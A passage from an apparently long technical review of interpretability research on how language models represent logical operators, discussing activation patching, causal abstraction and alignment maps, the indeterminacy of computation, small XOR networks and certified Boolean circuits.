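These effects are large, with accuracy falling from 94.8 to 53.0 per cent when the top 64 mixed heads were ablated. But the random heads are a weak control, because Chen and colleagues drew them from the heads left after selecting those whose ablation did the most damage. The comparison confirms on new prompts that the selected heads matter. The researchers sorted these heads into three kinds by their attention patterns. To confirm the heads' roles, they would have to show that ablating each kind damages a different step. The results were also less clear in the other model families. Llama's accuracy started at only 60.2 per cent and fell to about 55 whichever kind of head they ablated, while ablating even random heads badly damaged Mistral's performance.

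The main limitation for AND and OR is how the researchers made the pairs of prompts. In 19,808 of 20,000 pairs, they changed only the truth values in the facts. In the other 192, they replaced the formula because no change of facts could alter the answer. The patching experiments therefore traced the facts and the expected answer, and almost never varied the operator.

Patching the state at the operator's position had a negligible effect. This shows that little information about the changed facts passes through that position, not that the models ignore the operator. When the formula comes before the facts, the state there is identical in both runs, so patching it can't have any effect.

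Some of the study's accuracy figures concern AND and OR more directly. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B solved 86.1 per cent of the problems based on "A or not A", but only 54.1 per cent of those based on "A and not A". Reading "and" as "or" could produce this gap, but so could a general tendency to answer "true". The model also solved 98.1 per cent of problems based on the commutative law, whose example is "A and B", so it doesn't always treat the two words as the same. The interventions can't explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues applied them only to pairs in which the model got both prompts right. With the facts first, those pairs made up about 76 per cent of the total for the Qwen3 models and under 40 per cent for the other two.

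They also acknowledge they don't know what the models' MLP layers compute. These layers transform the state at each position separately and could be where a model applies the truth table.

### An intervention that does target an operator

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", with versions that contain "not". Any city except Madrid would be a sensible answer to the negated question. When models answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model, including 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. People rarely ask such questions, so some of these answers may come from models treating "not" as a mistake.

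To find the mechanism, the researchers studied cases where models did change their answer. In Gemma 3-12B, adding "not" shifted the state at the last token of the prompt in a similar direction for many questions. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases, which is good evidence that the model uses this direction to process "not".

The later layers then weaken the retrieval of "Madrid" and promote a favourite alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". This often gives a correct answer, but the truth conditions of NOT require excluding the original answer, whatever it is. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated the original answer more often when they were confident in it and when it was itself the favourite alternative.

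An equivalent shortcut would be a state for OR that favours "true" and a state for AND that favours "false". In the earlier table, these states would produce the same pattern as states that represent the operator. The rows where AND and OR agree can't show where an operator is represented, but they can reveal this shortcut, because the OR state would change the answer for "p AND q" even when p and q are both false.

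### "France or Spain or Germany or France"

"A or B or C or A" has the same truth table as "A or B or C", so saying that someone will go to "France or Spain or Germany or France" seems redundant. It sounds more natural after a sentence about studying philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) tries to explain this by examining what happens inside language models.

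They first asked people to complete such sentences. After a context of this kind, 72.3 per cent repeated the first item, compared with 28.2 per cent after a plain list that also mentioned it twice. Most of the 12 language models behaved similarly, though the smallest did worse. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families and had at most about 7 billion weights, so the results may not apply to current large models.

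For the causal test, the context linked one mention of France to physics and the other to maths. The researchers copied the state at each of the two later mentions into another "France" that could belong with either subject. The state from the first mention made the model more likely to continue with "physics", and the state from the second made "maths" more likely. The copied word was the same both times, so the difference must come from information about the context. The test is well controlled, but it changes the subject that goes with France, while the "or" is the same in every prompt.

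The second part of the explanation concerns induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "Germany or", such a head can attend to what followed "Germany or" earlier in the text and copy "France". The researchers examined nine heads in Llama 2 that earlier work had found important for repeating sentences. These attended strongly to the second "France" in the context when the order of the words matched, but not after the plain list. The researchers didn't disable the heads, though, so this part of the evidence is only correlational.

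Copying would also explain why the models were less likely to repeat the country when the context had "France or Germany" in place of "Germany or France". Truth conditions don't depend on this order. Neither does the analysis by the philosopher Matt Mandelkern that inspired the study, which reads "p or q" as

(p ∨ q) ∧ ◇p ∧ ◇q

where ◇p means that p is possible. People showed no significant effect of order, though the researchers warn that their data may be noisy. Boguraev and colleagues leave open whether the models' states encode anything like Mandelkern's analysis.

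Their control also removed "or" from the context along with the two subjects, so it can't isolate the effect of "or". Replacing every "or" with "and" would be a useful comparison. If the models repeated "France" just as often and the same heads attended to it, the mechanism would have little to do with disjunction in particular.

### How patching can mislead

A patching experiment can vary the operator correctly and still give a misleading result, partly because the direction of copying matters. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a network that needs two components to work in order to give the right answer. Restoring only one of them in a failing run changes nothing, but disrupting either one in a working run breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one fixes a failing run, but disrupting only one in a working run changes nothing. This is duality again, with "working"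 and "broken" in place of true and false. Researchers therefore need to copy states both from OR to AND and from AND to OR.

Other parts of the network can also compensate for an intervention and hide its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so a head can be important even if patching it changes little.

The choice of measure can hide an effect or create a misleading one. Researchers often use the logit difference, which here is the network's raw score for "true" minus its score for "false". On "p AND q" with one part true, the difference should be clearly negative. A patch that only damages the network tends to bring the two scores closer together, which can look like partial success in turning AND into OR. Checking each score separately helps detect this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*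 (2023) reports that results can vary with the measure and with how researchers alter the prompt. It recommends replacing tokens, as in exchanging "and" and "or".

A deeper problem is that patching can put the network into a state it would never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first number from the state (r, 0) and the second from the state (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also found that three common methods produce unnatural states in practice. One of these methods shifts states by an average difference, much as Yoon and colleagues did. Copying a whole state avoids mixing numbers within one vector, but the network still has to combine a state from an OR sentence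 with neighbouring states from an AND sentence.

This does no harm if later layers ignore the unnatural part. But it can also activate a pathway that the network never uses when it reads "or", and the answer might then change from "false" to "true" as the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues stress that unnatural states don't by themselves invalidate a method, since the harm depends on what the researcher claims. They also show that an extra training penalty can keep patched states closer to natural ones, without loss of accuracy in a test on a model with 7 billion weights.

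The risk is greater when researchers patch only part of a state, along directions they have searched for. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows in two realistic settings that patching along arbitrary directions can give a false picture of how a network works. Researchers with more freedom to choose the directions can more easily find some that produce the predicted answers, even if the network does not use them.

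## When several logical descriptions fit one network

Several descriptions of a network can still fit the results of even a well-controlled intervention, and some may contain an AND where others contain an OR. A unit that is on only when both of its inputs are on, like the voltage gate described earlier, is an AND gate if "on" means true and an OR gate if "on" means false. Measuring the unit more closely can't distinguish these descriptions, because both predict the same measurements.

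### What makes a unit an AND gate

Philosophers call this problem the indeterminacy of computation. Oron Shagrir made it harder with the example of a device with three voltage levels. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium in all other cases.

| What counts as true | When the output is true | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| High only | Both inputs are high | AND |
| High or medium | At least one input is high or medium | OR |

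High means true and low means false on both readings, which differ only in where the boundary lies. The same problem arises in neural networks because their units take a continuous range of values. For example, a unit that adds p and q can count as AND or as OR, depending on the threshold a probe applies to the sum.

Shagrir concludes that a device's physical structure doesn't determine which function it computes, and that what the device's states represent helps determine this. If he is right, a researcher can't first establish that a network computes OR and then use this to show that one of its states means OR.

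Gualtiero Piccinini, who explains computation in terms of mechanisms and their functions, replies that the rest of the system or its environment can determine which description is correct, without appeal to representation. Joe Dewhurst argues instead that the physical structure does determine the computation, and that "AND" and "OR" are two labels for the same computation.

Piccinini's reply works well for the three-level device. If the next component reacts to medium and low voltage in the same way, the device serves as an AND gate in that system. The reply works less well when the labels of a two-level gate are swapped. Suppose such a gate runs a sprinkler when two smoke sensors are both on. We can say that the sprinkler runs when there is smoke at A and B, or that it stays off when the air is clear at A or B. Both statements are true of the same wiring. The AND reading is more natural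 only because the sensors are there to detect smoke, so we treat "on" as the state that indicates something.

Dewhurst's answer seems the best one for a two-level gate by itself. But when a language model answers in English, its readers already use "true" for true sentences, which fixes the labels at the output. Exchanging labels also can't make ∧ and ∨ alike in a network that handles both, because the exchange turns each into the other at the same time, as it does with training text.

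### Two algorithms with the same truth table

Relabelled descriptions predict the same result for every measurement, whereas some rival descriptions predict the same final output but different intermediate steps. For example, (P ∧ Q) ∨ (Q ∧ R) and Q ∧ (P ∨ R) have the same truth table, since both are true exactly when Q is true and at least one of P and R is true. A network could compute this function in different ways. The And-Or-And algorithm computes P ∧ Q and Q ∧ R, then combines them with OR. The And-Or algorithm computes P ∨ R, then combines the result with Q using AND.

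An intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. In the base run, P, Q and R are all false. In the source run, P and Q are true and R is false. The intervention copies an intermediate value from the source run into the base run. In And-Or-And, the copied value is P ∧ Q, which is true, so the final OR outputs true. In And-Or, the copied value is P ∨ R, which is also true, but the output stays false because Q is still false in the base run.

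In a real network, this test alone could be misleading, because importing a state that carried the finished answer would also make the output true. The table lists the output for each of four things the imported state could carry.

| Base run | Source run | P ∧ Q | P ∨ R | Q | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false | Only P and Q true | true | false | false | true |
| All false | Only Q and R true | false | false | false | true |
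| Only Q true | Only P true | false | true | false | false |
| Only P true | Only Q true | false | false | true | false |

Each column has a different pattern, so the four tests together identify what the state carries, but not how to label it. Copying a value has the same effect whatever we call it, so results that fit P ∧ Q also fit ¬P ∨ ¬Q with "on" and "off" exchanged.

The same difficulty arises when the operator is a symbol in the input. A machine that reads "p ∧ q" or "p ∨ q" from left to right needs only three states once it has read the operator. After "false ∧" the answer will be false whatever q is, and after "true ∨" it will be true. After either "true ∧" or "false ∨" the answer is the value of q, so the machine can be in the same state for both. It then evaluates every sentence correctly without always recording which operator it read. If the four beginnings are equally common,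 a probe on the machine's state at this point can identify the operator at most 75 per cent of the time. The description "it remembers the operator and then applies the truth table" would fit the machine's outputs but not its internal states.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested And-Or-And and And-Or on small networks as part of a critique of causal abstraction. In causal abstraction, an algorithm is a set of variables with rules for computing each one from earlier ones. A network implements the algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm's variables.

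To say which interventions correspond, a researcher needs an alignment map, φ. It converts a hidden state into a new list of numbers of the same length, and the researcher assigns some of these numbers to each variable. The map must be reversible. An interchange intervention on P ∧ Q then has three steps:

1. Run the network on the source input and apply φ to its hidden state.
2. Run it on the base input, apply φ again, and replace the numbers assigned to P ∧ Q with those from the source.
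3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the remaining layers.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize this share while keeping the network frozen.

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is, so each variable must occupy its own neurons. A linear map can rotate or reflect the state, so a variable can occupy any set of directions. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which researchers can make more complex by adding layers or widening them.

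The input for the logic task consists of six vectors. P is true if the first two are equal, Q if the next two are, and R if the last two are. The networks had three hidden layers of 24 units, and those with ordinary training solved the task perfectly. The researchers also trained some networks to use a particular algorithm, which makes the right description known in advance. These are the accuracies in the second layer:

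| Algorithm used in training | And-Or-And, linear map | And-Or, linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | perfect | about 0.75 | almost no difference |
| And-Or | about 0.65 | perfect | perfect for both |

The intervention should change the output in half of the test cases, so an intervention with no effect would score about 0.5. The linear map identifies the right algorithm in both networks, but the non-linear map doesn't distinguish between the algorithms. This supports using linear maps, but the test was easy for them because the special training had placed each variable in its own neurons.

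With ordinary training, the correct algorithm is unknown and the choice of map matters even more. Linear maps fitted And-Or better than And-Or-And, especially in the network's later layers, where the score for And-Or-And fell towards 0.5. Non-linear maps with ten layers fitted both algorithms almost perfectly. With only one layer, even small non-linear maps fitted And-Or-And nearly perfectly, but And-Or never reached a perfect score in the network's second layer. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may first encode And-Or-And simply and later in a non-linear form.

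### Why a flexible enough map can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, which are the kind researchers use in practice. It makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
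- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a lookup table into the map. Every input has its own hidden state, so the map can assign each state a unique number and store that number in every coordinate. The coordinate assigned to P ∧ Q then identifies the whole input, which is enough to compute P ∧ Q even if the network never computed it.

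After an interchange, one coordinate has the source's serial number and the others have the base's. This mixture never occurs in an ordinary run, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any hidden state that isn't already in use. The intervention succeeds because the proof defines φ⁻¹ to send the mixture to a state from which the later layers give the output the algorithm requires.

The theorem makes claims about the steps between input and output uninformative, but it doesn't make AND and OR interchangeable. It assumes a fixed interpretation of the inputs and outputs, and it requires the algorithm and the network to solve the same task. A network that computes P ∧ Q therefore can't count as computing P ∨ Q.

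It shows only that a map exists, not that training would find it. In a related task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, the researchers tested an algorithm that copies the first vector and does all the computation in the last step. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training interventions almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million, so the map probably wasn't flexible enough.

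In other cases, training found maps that fit networks with random weights well, so a good fit doesn't show that a network uses the algorithm. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent on the equality task, and often on the logic task too.

The researchers then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they fitted to the models has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights at every size.

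The theorem doesn't cover these random networks because they don't solve the task. But every scored run includes an intervention, so it passes through the trained map, which can perform a computation that the network lacks. This is the causal version of a problem with probes, which can learn to evaluate formulas themselves.

### Ways to restrict the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. During training of the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. So Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to see the linear result as more informative, though they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. They can also miss an operator that the network encodes non-linearly.

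Researchers can also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that the field never resolved the same question for probes. Controls such as Hewitt and Liang's random labels can still help detect memorisation.

Testing the map on new material is more promising, because it can expose a false fit that the ordinary test misses. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the largest Pythia model with random weights. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

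This is less clearly useful for choosing between two algorithms in a trained network. On the logic task, the test inputs were already new, and non-linear maps fitted both And-Or-And and And-Or to them almost perfectly. A stricter test would hold back whole combinations of truth values from training. For instance, a researcher could train the map without any case in which the base has P, Q and R all false and the source has P and Q true, then test it on only those cases. A map that had memorised what to do with each combination would have no memorised answer for them.

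### How many descriptions fit a small XOR network

More than one description can fit a network even when the map is restricted. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They borrowed a term from statistics, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards for validity.

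There are two common strategies for finding a logical description of a network. One starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole, and then interprets its units as logic gates. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. In a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR perfectly, neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Only two candidate algorithms were tested, yet both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

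An even smaller XOR network shows what a valid interpretation requires. It has two hidden units and an output:

h₁ = max(0, p + q)

h₂ = max(0, p + q − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both true | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₂ is positive only when both inputs are true, so it looks like AND. The unit h₁ has three values, like Shagrir's device, so by itself it could be OR or AND. But Méloux and colleagues require interpretations to be consistent, meaning that each gate's value must follow from the values of the gates that feed into it. If h₁ and h₂ were both AND, both would be false when no input is true and when exactly one is, although the network's output differs between these two cases. Consistency therefore rules out AND for h₁ and leaves OR.

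The rule allows us to call h₁ either OR or its negation, and h₂ either AND or its negation, which gives four consistent interpretations. For example, the network computes XOR as "OR and not AND" under one interpretation and as "neither not-OR nor AND" under another.

These four descriptions differ only in their labels and predict the same effect for every intervention, so choosing between them matters little. It's more serious when two descriptions place the same variable in different neurons, or compute the output through different steps, and both still pass every test. It's hard to predict from XOR how serious this problem will be in larger networks. XOR has only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and a function with more inputs allows many more tests, but a larger network also has many more places where a variable could be.

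Méloux and colleagues don't require an explanation to be unique. They discuss accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict or control the network, as well as adopting stricter criteria or requiring several kinds of evidence to agree. The first option is often enough for the conjunction-disjunction problem, because researchers can claim that a network responds correctly to ∧ and ∨ without knowing the steps it follows. They do need to know those steps if they claim to have found its OR gate.

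### Attention in bracket languages

Researchers often infer a Transformer's algorithm from its attention patterns, as Chen and colleagues did when they sorted attention heads into kinds. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that this can mislead even for a language with no meaning. They studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. Fully bracketed formulas need the same kind of nesting, since the brackets determine which parts an operator joins.

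The textbook way to process such a string is with a stack. A machine puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the bracket on top is always the next one that may be closed. A Transformer that worked like this might attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that did.

Wen and colleagues looked for the weakest condition under which a two-layer Transformer predicts perfectly on strings of any length. They assumed that the first layer's output depends only on each bracket's type and depth. A matched pair in the earlier text should then have no effect on later predictions, because the pair is finished. The condition they derived, which they call balance, is

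(e(open) − e(close))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(x) − e(y)) = 0

Here e gives the first layer's vector for a bracket, W_K and W_Q are the weights that determine attention in the second layer, "open" and "close" are a matching pair, and x and y are any two closing brackets that might attend to that pair. The equation means that the difference between the pair's two attention scores is the same for x as for y. The ratio of their attention weights is therefore constant, so the network can make the pair's two contributions cancel for every closing bracket that attends to them.

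Under some further technical conditions, balance is both necessary and sufficient for perfect prediction. Balance places very few limits on attention. A head can even spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, and an observer would learn nothing about brackets from that pattern.

Standard training produced such opaque solutions too. Wen and colleagues' two-layer Transformers reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but their attention typically didn't follow the stack pattern. Networks with more balanced attention tended to generalise better, and training networks to balance their attention improved their performance on longer strings. The theory therefore identified a useful property of the networks, but that property is a relation between several weights and can't be seen in any single attention pattern.

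By the same reasoning, a network may handle ∧ and ∨ correctly even if one of its heads doesn't attend to them. Wen and colleagues stress that their argument applies to methods that examine one component at a time and doesn't contradict work that traces a whole circuit.

### Networks built from a known circuit

Another way to avoid guessing the algorithm is to choose it before building the network. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) learn a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from some rows of a truth table and then convert it into a neural network.

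The method looks for the input variables that most affect the errors of its current circuit. It fits a small formula to those variables, using a standard program for simplifying logic, and combines this formula with the existing circuit by XOR. Where the new formula is true, XOR flips the circuit's answer, so each round can correct earlier mistakes. When the rounds end, the method replaces every gate with a few units whose weights it already knows. If s is the number of true inputs and r the number of inputs, the gates are

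AND = max(0, s − r + 1) − max(0, s − r)

OR = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1)

With two inputs, AND is 1 only when s = 2, and OR is 1 when s is 1 or 2. The two-input XOR gate is the network h₁ − 2h₂ from above, followed by one more unit.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the finished network gives the same output as the circuit for every combination of true and false inputs, including those absent from the training data. They also record which units compute which gate. They claim only that each group of units computes its gate, not that each unit has a meaning by itself. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs between 0 and 1, and further training can destroy it.

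It also doesn't guarantee that the circuit is right. A separate theorem limits the share of wrong rows, but it assumes that the method finds the relevant variables and uses fresh data in each round. In one experiment, the target depended on 8 of 20 variables, and the method could use only 6 in each round. Even when trained on the complete truth table, its network got only 91.8 per cent of rows right, while an ordinary network of the same size got them all. When a target depended on 8 of 15 variables and the method could use 8 per round, its network got 99.3 per cent right with just 1,000 examples, compared with 72.7 per cent for the ordinary network. How accurate a readable network is compared with an ordinary one therefore depends heavily on whether the function suits the method.

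These networks also take truth values as input and compute one fixed function, so they never have to interpret ∧ or ∨ as symbols in a text. A network can therefore contain a certified AND gate without representing what "and" means.

The certificate also does not make the description unique. The method writes each round's formula as an OR of ANDs, so if it learned Q ∧ (P ∨ R) in a single round, it would build (P ∧ Q) ∨ (Q ∧ R). The network would have units for P ∧ Q and Q ∧ R but none for P ∨ R, and it would behave like And-Or-And under the interventions in the earlier table. A flexible enough alignment map might still fit And-Or to it, but we would know which algorithm its designers had built into it.
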